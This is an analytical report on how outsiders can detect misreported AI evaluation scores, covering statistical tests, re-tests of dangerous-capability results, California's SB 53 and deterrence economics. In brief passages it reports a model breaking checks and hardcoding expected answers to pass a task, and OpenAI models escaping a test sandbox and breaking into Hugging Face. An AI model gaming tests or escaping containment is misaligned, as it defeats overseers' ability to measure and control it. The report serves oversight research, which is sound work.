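A weaker bias is much harder to find. If only 60% of gaps are favourable, she will tend to lose money by betting on 75%, because each release typically shrinks her winnings by about 3%. Even with the ideal bet, which is more cautious, she would need about 149 releases to reach $20. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* calls constructing sufficiently powerful e-values the practical challenge, and it would be a challenge here too.

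E-values also don't solve the problem of shared methods. Each bet is fair only if the next gap is equally likely to go either way, given everything the bettor has already seen. If a company's software consistently gives its models more time, eight favourable gaps make a ninth more likely, and the bettor can win a lot because of a difference in set-up.

To combine evidence from several companies, she could run a separate bet on each and average the results. The average keeps its 5% guarantee even when the bets are correlated, but it dilutes evidence against any single company. If eight of nine bets had lost almost everything, the ninth would have to reach $180 to bring the average to $20, which takes about 40 releases at 14% growth per release.

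The wait would be shorter with a bet on every test question rather than on every release. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops e-values for audits in which the auditor chooses new cases based on earlier results. Such an audit could quickly show that a model fails on certain kinds of cases. To show that the developer reported unfairly, the auditor would still need something from the developer to compare those results with.

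### How much outside data exists

An independent re-run for every report is a long way off. The *Evaluation Cards* audit covers 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, but 98.2% of its model-benchmark pairs have results from only one reporter. That leaves about 900 pairs to compare, and both the developer and an outsider had published results for only 180 of them. The developers' entries for those 180 pairs omitted both of the basic settings needed for a re-run, the randomness of the answers and their maximum length.

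Even heavily tested models have gaps in their test coverage. A guide on the Evaluation Cards website uses the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which has 12 results from Anthropic and 27 from outsiders. All three finance results came from outsiders, so nobody could use them to check Anthropic's reporting.

Of the 181 multi-organisation groups, 94 (52%) disagreed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This share depends heavily on what counts as a comparison. It falls to 7.2% among all pairs with more than one reporter, most of which have no metric that two organisations both scored. On the project's live website, which holds a larger collection, the disagreement between parties is 21%.

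None of these figures measures how often reporting is biased. The project flags a group of scores whenever the highest and lowest are far enough apart, regardless of which organisation reported the higher one, so a disagreement between two outside organisations also counts. Chance alone can trigger a flag, since two extra correct answers on a 30-question test add 6.7 points. The gap also tends to widen as more organisations test a model, even if they all use the same method.

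Differences in method can change scores by far more than any plausible bias. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) built the database behind the audit. In *Every Eval Ever*, they report that LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, scored 63.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with one set of test software and 48.8 with another. They also re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks with public official results and compared the two sets of results question by question. On one benchmark, a model called Pythia scored zero in the official results because its recorded answers were empty, but it gave real answers and earned some points in the re-run. On another, the two runs used different questions despite following the same recipe, because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows.

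Some apparent disagreements may come from treating different models or benchmarks as the same one. For GPT-5, the audit found scores on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. For "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it found 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Llama 3.2 came in several sizes, so the 41-point gap seems more likely to reflect two different models than conflicting results for one. In samples the project checked, its automatic matching identified 98.3% of model names correctly but only 77.4% of benchmark names. The project acknowledges that such errors can make scores look less comparable than they are.

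To measure bias, an evaluator would need to keep the direction of each gap, separate developers' results from outsiders', and compare only results with the same model version, questions and settings. The evaluator could start with the 180 pairs, but few, if any, could meet the last condition because the developers' settings are missing.

### When models, tests and staff change

Pooling assumes that the bias stays roughly the same while the evidence accumulates, and four years is a long time for that in AI. OpenAI's nine listed reports run from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, and in about the same period GPQA Diamond went from a useful test to one on which leading models score nearly the maximum. Workroom Productions notes that the assessment section of Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 had six pages. The whole Mythos Preview card, published less than two years later, had more than 200. The people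 who choose the tests and write the reports also change, and a new head of testing might apply a stricter or looser standard.

A test that would eventually catch a constant bias can therefore miss an intermittent one. Suppose a company's bias makes 75% of gaps favourable for nine releases, and the company then starts reporting honestly. By then the bettor will typically have turned $1 into about $3.20, well short of $20, and eight honest releases will bring her back to roughly where she began. She could start again with a new dollar whenever the company changes its methods, but she would lose the evidence she had gathered. If she chose the most incriminating starting point after seeing the results, she would be reporting selectively herself.

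A shorter window avoids some of this. Seventeen of the 28 reports appeared between June and September 2026, including at least one from each of the nine companies. With a within-company correlation of 0.5, these 17 provide as much information about average bias as 9.0 independent reports, slightly more than the 8.6 for the full list, because OpenAI and Anthropic make up a smaller share of them. An evaluator interested in the industry's average bias could therefore re-run four months of releases and ignore the previous year. But no company has more than five reports in the window. OpenAI has only two, and two of Anthropic's five describe the same model.

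## Outside re-tests of dangerous capability scores

When outsiders re-run tests of advertised abilities, their scores usually differ from the company's by a few points. For dangerous capabilities, where a low score suits the company, some published gaps are far larger. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman collected three examples on the blog AI Lab Watch. One score more than doubled when another organisation ran the test, one rose almost fivefold when the company recalculated it, and one went from 5% to 100%. The models are long out of date, but the original documents show how hard it is to identify the cause of even a very large gap.

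### RE-Bench: 0.21 or 0.51

RE-Bench, a benchmark from METR, sets machine-learning research problems that take a skilled person several hours. A model scores 0 if it doesn't improve on the solution it started with and 1 if it matches an expert's. Anthropic ran four of the tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported an average of 0.24. According to AI Lab Watch, the previous model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.21 on the same tasks when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. The 0.30 difference between the two testers is ten times the 0.03 difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

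Anthropic attributed the difference to "internal infrastructural differences", said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and promised to narrow the gap in a future release. Stein-Perlman suspected weaker elicitation but said there might be a good reason for it. In *New website analyzing AI companies model evals*, he also acknowledges that METR's way of reporting results is complicated and that he had not investigated it.

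That concession matters, because Google later applied METR's method to its own results. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives a RE-Bench score of 0.73, "recalculated using METR's methodology". The original figure was about 0.15, according to AI Lab Watch, which explains that the new one gives the model several attempts. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each attempt scores either 0 or 1. A model that succeeds in 15% of attempts then averages 0.15, but if testers count only the best of eight attempts, its expected score is:

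1 − 0.85⁸ = 0.73

By the same arithmetic, counting the best of three attempts would raise 0.21 to 0.51. RE-Bench gives partial credit, so these attempt counts are not the ones anyone used. But the scoring rule alone could plausibly explain the whole gap between Anthropic's and METR's results.

The right rule depends on the danger. AI Lab Watch argues for several attempts because real users can try again and keep the best output. This argument is convincing for a task such as speeding up a program, where anyone can time the result, but less convincing for a cyberattack in which the first failed attempt alerts the defenders.

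The correction did not change Google's conclusion. The card's text still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance on average, and Google still judged it below both thresholds for automated AI research, though for the lower one it wrote "Likely no". Google's argument is coherent, because it rested on the model's poor median performance, which counting the best attempts does not improve. But a reader who compared only the headline scores in the two editions of the card would have thought that the model had moved most of the way to expert level.

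### Meta's cyber tests: 5% or 100%

The third gap has a clearer cause, which is that the re-test gave the model tools. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests whether language models can exploit flaws such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for that data. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, gave a model tools to work through code as a human researcher would. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* reports that the score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00, and the score on a harder set of memory tests rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

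The Project Zero researchers got these scores with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, so this was not a re-test of a company's report on its own model. It does undermine the low scores that Meta had taken as evidence that language models, as they stood, were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Meta's conclusion may still have been right at the time, since the researchers called the work their model did "admittedly rather basic" and far from autonomous hacking.

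*New website analyzing AI companies model evals* reports that Meta, in its next version of the benchmark, acknowledged the missing tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method. By then Meta had reason to know that the method understated what models could do. Its disclosure of the limitation suggests that it was not trying to hide the problem.

### Easy to detect, hard to explain

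Testers can detect gaps this large with very little data. If a model's true success rate were 5%, it would have a 1 in 400 chance of succeeding in both of two independent attempts. RE-Bench scores are noisier. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.4 (an illustrative figure), two testers need about 28 runs each, or seven per task, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.30. They would need more than 6,000 runs each for a gap of 0.02, which is about the size that Epoch AI's GPQA check would usually have missed.

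The gap combines differences in elicitation, differences in scoring, chance and any deliberate understatement, and an outsider cannot separate these using only the two published averages. Sharing transcripts would help, because METR and Anthropic could each score the other's runs by its own rule. If Anthropic's runs scored 0.45 under METR's rule, for example, scoring would explain 0.24 of the 0.30 gap and leave 0.06 for elicitation and chance. The transcripts still would not reveal the motive, because a team that ran out of time and a team that stopped trying on purpose can leave identical transcripts.

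The direction of the gaps is weak evidence of bias. Anthropic's score for the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below the outsider's on RE-Bench, where a low score suits the company, and 10 points above Epoch AI's on GPQA Diamond, where a high score does. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, both would suit the company one time in four by chance. The gaps in all three of Stein-Perlman's cases also suit the company, but Stein-Perlman chose them as examples of poor elicitation and calls them "cherry-picked", so they can't show how common such gaps are.

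There is no true score to settle whether the company or the outside tester was right, but the higher score carries more weight when assessing danger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model that completes a task can do at least that much, whereas a failure may only reflect the test. Companies revise their own figures upwards for this reason. Google notes that Gemini 1.5 Pro had become significantly better at its hacking challenges since the original report, probably because of further training and better software around the model.

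The exception is when the model cheats. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked to speed up a training program, broke some of the program's checks and then wrote the expected answers into the code so that it would pass. An outsider who missed this would have reported too high a score, and the difference from the company's own score would have made an honest company look as if it were hiding something.

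### From re-tests to reviews in 2026

By 2026 many of these tests had become too easy for leading models, which left outsiders with fewer useful tests to re-run. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Because the model had reached the ceiling on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR examined that argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material.

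METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so every respondent could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. The survey also had a table of questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

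Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up on only the alarming answers can bias the results even if nobody pressures staff, just as double-checking only disappointing scores can. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

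Re-running a benchmark could not have uncovered any of this. But METR agreed with the conclusion partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. That kind of evidence doesn't exist when a company decides whether to launch a model. The review also covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6, so it left out Claude Mythos Preview.

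Government testers have come closer to re-running a company's own tests. In 2026, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score and then found the model weaker on tests that CAISI chose. It was checking advertised abilities, on which DeepSeek would have liked higher scores. A comparable check on a dangerous capability would have to look for scores that are too low, so it would have to account for any abilities a tester might have failed to draw out.

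### Showing that a capability is absent

A company that wants to launch without extra safeguards often has to show that its model cannot do something. Suppose that the model fails all of n independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Thirty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%. That rate would be alarming for a model that helps with weapons, because a patient user can keep asking.

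Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, turn this into a one-sided test. The null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above a safety limit p₀, and the tester may declare the capability absent only if the results would be improbable for so capable a model. With a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at the limit, the exact binomial calculation gives these numbers of trials:

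| Success rate to rule out | Trials needed with no successes | Trials needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The table includes the last column because a rule that allows no successes often fails safe models. A model whose true success rate is a tenth of the limit would fail about a quarter of the time. With the larger number of trials and one success allowed, the same model would fail 8% of the time.

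Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also develop a sequential version, based on Wald's test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They also correct for testing several capabilities at once, since each extra test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck. With ten capabilities, the simplest correction (dividing the 5% by ten) raises the number of trials needed for each from 299 to 528. They applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that had reported a capability as absent were too small to support the policy claims made for them.

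One of Anthropic's own results could have fallen below its threshold by chance. The company would rule out a level of software engineering skill if Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in fewer than 20% of trials on a task of removing near-duplicate data. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would score that low or lower 26% of the time, and the upper 95% bound on the rate is 28%. Anthropic had better evidence from another test, in which the model solved 23% of 42 hard programming problems, about four standard errors below the 50% threshold.

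Under this kind of test, a company that runs too few trials cannot clear its model, whereas a small sample protects a company from a forensic test. A regulator who adopted the rule would give companies a reason to test more.

It would not give companies a reason to test well, because poor elicitation makes a model more likely to fail, which is the result the company needs. If someone had run Meta's buffer overflow tests 1,000 times without tools, they would have got a narrow confidence interval around 5% for something a model could do every time with tools. The trials must also be independent, and a hundred attempts at one question are little evidence of how the model would do on the next.

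Repeated attempts help show whether a model can do a single task. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. A model with exactly a 10% success rate would still fail all ten tries 35% of the time.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI models that grow more dangerous over time. In its theoretical model, testers estimate danger by the most severe capability they detect, so the estimate can be too low but not too high. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r, the probability of missing an AI model that is a distance d past a threshold is e^(−rd). This probability falls to 5% when rd reaches 3, which is the same 3 as in 3/n. Halving the tests' sensitivity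 doubles how far past the threshold an AI model can go before testers have a 95% chance of noticing.

### Days instead of weeks

Good elicitation takes time, and in 2026 outside testers had little of it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July, reports that some had days before a release instead of the weeks they used to get. Several testers often shared one connection to the model, and their use of it was capped. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that limited access, information and time make outside evaluations less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* names CAISI, a government tester, alongside METR and Apollo Research among those who lack the time and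 access they need.

A rushed re-test also tends to underestimate a model's capabilities. For example, a company might report 60% on a virology test when fair testing would have given 70%. If an outsider with three days and a usage cap also gets only 60%, the company will appear to have reported accurately.

Cost also limits the tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cyber benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, the 299 separate flaws needed to rule out a 1% success rate would cost about $15 million to $30 million.

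OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls outside evaluations critical and offers advice on making them valid. It says many earlier ones treated models like chatbots, which suggests that outside testers can also elicit capabilities poorly. But the companies decide who gets access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side".

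METR's agreement to review the risk report gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. As long as such vetoes exist, anyone who pools published reviews to look for bias may have a sample that the companies have filtered. Companies also summarise outsiders' work in their own documents. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, reports in a few sentences that outside experts found the model's answers on biological, radiological and nuclear risks accurate but too general to act on. It gives no scores that a reader could compare with Google's.

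### What happens after an adverse finding

A re-test can deter misreporting only if a bad result has negative consequences for the company. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of what companies do when outsiders find a risk. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

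For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to credit the finding publicly. The 154 would include any finding that led to a quiet fix, so the share that companies ignored is probably lower than 86%. But a quiet fix doesn't show other companies that an adverse finding has consequences.

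The findings concern risks in models, and few companies would see them as accusations of misreporting. A company could more easily dismiss an accusation based on a gap between two scores, since it could always attribute the gap to infrastructure or scoring. Governments have added little pressure so far. The Belfer Center study documents some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and this involved binding action in only one case.

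## California's reporting penalties and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so a misleading model report can break the law. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the first accusation under the law, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, has not led to any publicly known fine.

### What SB 53 forbids

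AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their framework, the safety policy that the law requires them to write, publish and obey. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

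The ban therefore probably doesn't cover an inflated GPQA score in an advertisement, but it probably does cover a virology score that is too low if the company uses the score to argue that its model can't help build a weapon. The law doesn't specify whether a single test result counts as a statement about catastrophic risk, so a court would have to decide.

SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A fabricated score would not be in good faith. A labelling error that the company corrects within two days would probably meet both conditions. Weak elicitation is harder to judge, because a team may sincerely believe a low score that better testing would have doubled. The case would then depend on whether the team's effort was reasonable. A re-run can't show that, so a forensic test could prompt a case under SB 53 but is unlikely to be enough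 to win one.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so five misleading scores in one system card might be one violation or five. The fine applies only to companies above the revenue threshold, so a smaller frontier developer could break the first rule without having to pay it.

Earlier drafts of the bill were tougher. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The audits might have mattered most, since auditors could have looked for misreporting that outsiders can't see.

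Without audits, the law relies more on staff to come forward. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections don't cover contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill, or disclosures to journalists and outside evaluators. The law offers no reward, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large cases.

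### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking the law by not following its own rules, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had launched the model without these safeguards.

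OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the watchdog had misread it. It said the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had included this clarification in the safety report it published with the model, and it said its tests had shown no such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

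OpenAI's defence rests on a self-assessment as well as on the disputed wording. The company acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. It took the lack of demonstrated long-range autonomy as sufficient reason to leave safeguards out. For cyber risk, by contrast, OpenAI explains in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but added safeguards because it could not rule this out.

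To win, the Attorney General would have to show either that the framework clearly required the safeguards or that OpenAI's claim about autonomy was false and unreasonable. The second would be very difficult to prove, because there is no agreed measure of autonomy to check the claim against.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No case under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since.

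*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a simpler accusation that The Midas Project made in September. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework to comply with SB 53, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Anyone can check this accusation without statistics by looking for the tiers in the system cards.

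California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different matter. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because companies must report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

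Even so, the complaint resembles a case under SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models and failed to follow its own policies. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The older law may also cost OpenAI more than SB 53 would. It allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations when a company misleads many people. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation.

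OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Critics say such rules would burden smaller competitors most, and a software executive raises this objection in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The proposals in these accounts would not raise the fine for a misleading statement.

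### Becker's model with false alarms

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a gamble. Suppose a company gains G by misreporting, and that if it does so, it has a probability p of receiving a punishment that costs it F. If it cares only about its average profit, misreporting pays when:

G > p × F

SB 53 caps the fine, F, at $1 million per violation. Even if punishment were certain, the fine alone would deter only violations that gain a company less than that. The gain from a misleading report could be much larger. For example, a company with $12 billion in annual revenue takes in about $100 million every three days, so avoiding a short delay to a major launch could be worth that much.

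Becker's formula leaves out false alarms. A statistical test sometimes flags honest companies too, and if a flag leads to punishment, honesty also has a cost. On average, a company that misreports gets G − power × F, and an honest one gets −(false-positive rate) × F. Honesty therefore pays only when:

(power − false-positive rate) × F > G

The economist Ivan Png made the same point about courts in 1986. Mistaken convictions weaken deterrence just as mistaken acquittals do, because both make punishment depend less on whether someone broke the law.

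Epoch AI's GPQA check had about an 11% chance of flagging a score inflated by 2 points and a 5% chance of flagging an honest one. Inflating the score therefore raised the chance of being flagged by about 6 percentage points, so deterring a company that stood to gain $100 million from it would take a penalty of $100 million / 0.06, or about $1.7 billion.

| Power | False-positive rate | Penalty that deters a $100 million gain | Largest gain that a $1 million fine deters |
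|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | none is large enough | $0 |
| 11% | 5% | $1.7 billion | $60,000 |
| 30% | 5% | $400 million | $250,000 |
| 80% | 5% | $133 million | $750,000 |

Restoring the $10 million maximum from the earlier drafts would multiply the last column by ten, but the largest figure would be only $7.5 million.

In practice, a flag would lead to an investigation before any fine. If investigators always cleared honest companies and always caught guilty ones, the necessary penalty would fall to $100 million / 0.11, or about $910 million. If they cleared every honest company but could prove only half of the guilty cases, the penalty would be about $1.8 billion. A careful investigation protects honest companies, but it can't catch a guilty one that the test never flagged.

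A penalty large enough to compensate for a weak test would also hurt honest companies. If every flag led to a $1.7 billion fine, an honest company would pay about $83 million per report on average and would have good reason to avoid publishing anything testable.

### Can a weak test deter anyway?

Companies release models repeatedly, so a check that usually misses a biased score has more chances to find one. If nine independent checks each have 11% power and a 5% false positive rate, the probability of at least one flag is 1 − 0.89⁹, or 65%, for a biased company and 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, for an honest one. The difference is 28 percentage points, up from 6 with a single check. If the company gains $100 million in total from bias and pays at most one penalty, the penalty needed to deter bias falls to about $360 million.

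That assumes nine misleading reports are worth no more to the company than one. If it gains $100 million from each, it gains $900 million, and a single penalty would have to be about $3.2 billion. If it pays a separate penalty for each flag, the calculation for each release is the same as before and repetition doesn't help.

Outsiders can detect inflation more reliably by averaging the gaps across the nine results. If a single gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, averaging nine independent gaps reduces it to 0.9. A constant 2-point inflation would then be flagged about 60% of the time, still with a 5% false-positive rate, and a penalty of about $180 million would deter inflation that brings a total gain of $100 million. But as with any pooled test, a constant difference in set-up would look like inflation.

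The risk of later discovery deters misreporting more than a forensic test does, because leaks and internal records are much more likely to expose a company that misreports than to incriminate an honest one. Suppose a company that misreports has a 20% chance of being exposed later by an employee or a lawsuit, and an honest company has none. Without any forensic test, a $500 million penalty would be enough to offset the $100 million gain from misreporting. Adding the GPQA check lowers the required penalty only to $420 million.

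There is some evidence that staff disclose problems with their companies' evaluations. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Epoch AI's GPQA check had not flagged Llama 4 Maverick, though LeCun's account doesn't establish that the GPQA score was affected. His account came about nine months after the launch, when Meta had already gained whatever benefit the scores brought.

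Legal investigations can also uncover facts that would never appear in a benchmark. The California Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the November complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details and handed over mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. A company deciding whether to misreport may therefore expect investigators to find only part of the evidence, possibly years later.

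A damaged reputation could cost more than any of these fines. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied hundreds of companies that US regulators had pursued for financial misrepresentation, and estimated that their reputational losses were more than seven times their total legal penalties. A company valued at $500 billion would lose $1.7 billion if its value fell by a third of 1%.

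However, the regulators in those cases had documents and witnesses. An unexplained gap between two benchmark scores is far less damaging, especially if most flags are false. Customers can also try the model themselves, and those who find it useful may not care that its GPQA score was 2 points too high. They might even prefer a company that understated its model's score on dangerous capabilities, because it added fewer restrictions. The reputational loss would have to come mainly from regulators, staff and the public.

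Companies may also be unsure how good the tests are. Suppose managers think the tests' power is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. A company that cares only about average profit will act as if it were 27.5%, so a penalty of about $440 million would be enough to deter it. A smaller penalty might deter managers who dislike uncertainty. But this works only while companies overestimate the tests, and they can easily calculate the power themselves. They can also learn from experience. The economist Lance Lochner found in 2007 that young people who committed crimes without being arrested came to think arrest was less likely.

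### What crime and tax research suggests

In Becker's simplest model, doubling the chance of punishment deters exactly as much as doubling the punishment. But Daniel Nagin's review of the evidence on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concluded that the certainty of being caught deters much more effectively than severe punishment. Severity can still have some effect. Helland and Tabarrok, in *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), found that California's law threatening 25 years to life for a third serious offence reduced felony arrests by 17–20% among people with two previous convictions that counted towards it. That is a small effect for such a large increase in punishment.

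This evidence may not apply to AI companies. Long prison sentences deter poorly partly because the extra years are far in the future, and many offenders act on impulse or know little about the penalties. A company has lawyers and makes decisions slowly, and a large fine affects it as soon as it is imposed. But its managers may not pay the fine themselves and may have left by then. *What Works?* (2016), a review of studies of corporate crime by Schell-Busey and colleagues, concluded that a mix of measures, including regular inspections, was likely to be more effective than any single measure.

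Tax is a closer comparison, because taxpayers also report on themselves and gain from errors in their favor. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) describes an experiment that Kleven and colleagues ran with the Danish tax authority. The authority randomly chose half of more than 40,000 taxpayers for thorough audits and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent some employees from both groups letters telling them they had either a 50% or a 100% chance of being audited, and sent others no letter.

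Employers and banks report most Danish income directly to the tax authority, and people had understated this income by well under 1%. They had understated income that only they reported by roughly 40%, although the same authority and penalties applied to both kinds. The comparison is imperfect because people with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from other taxpayers. The experiment also showed that enforcement changed behaviour. Previous audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, and the letters had a larger effect when they said an audit was certain. Neither changed what people reported when the authority already had the figures, since there was almost no cheating to deter.

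A company's scores are mostly like income that no third party reports to the tax authority. An independent re-run can serve as the employer's record only if it measures the same thing, and precisely enough that a mismatch is evidence of misreporting. A Danish tax inspector who compares a declared salary with an employer's record catches nearly all misreporting, with very few false alarms, but an outsider comparing two GPQA scores will miss more and raise more false alarms.

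An older experiment in Minnesota suggests that sophisticated taxpayers may respond differently. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian reported in 2001 that after being told by letter that their returns would be closely examined, low- and middle-income taxpayers tended to declare more income, but high-income taxpayers declared less, possibly because they and their advisers treated the return as an opening bid in a negotiation. A frontier company facing an investigation would probably have at least as much professional help as these taxpayers.

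### Other laws that reach evaluation claims

The European Union's AI Act sets by far the largest fines. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks and document the results, which the European Commission can demand to see. If a provider deliberately or negligently responds with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. Given the GPQA check's 6-point difference, that fine would deter a gain of up to $36 million, compared with $60,000 under SB 53. A fine of the full $1.7 billion would require a turnover of about $56 billion and the maximum penalty for a single misleading score, which seems unlikely.

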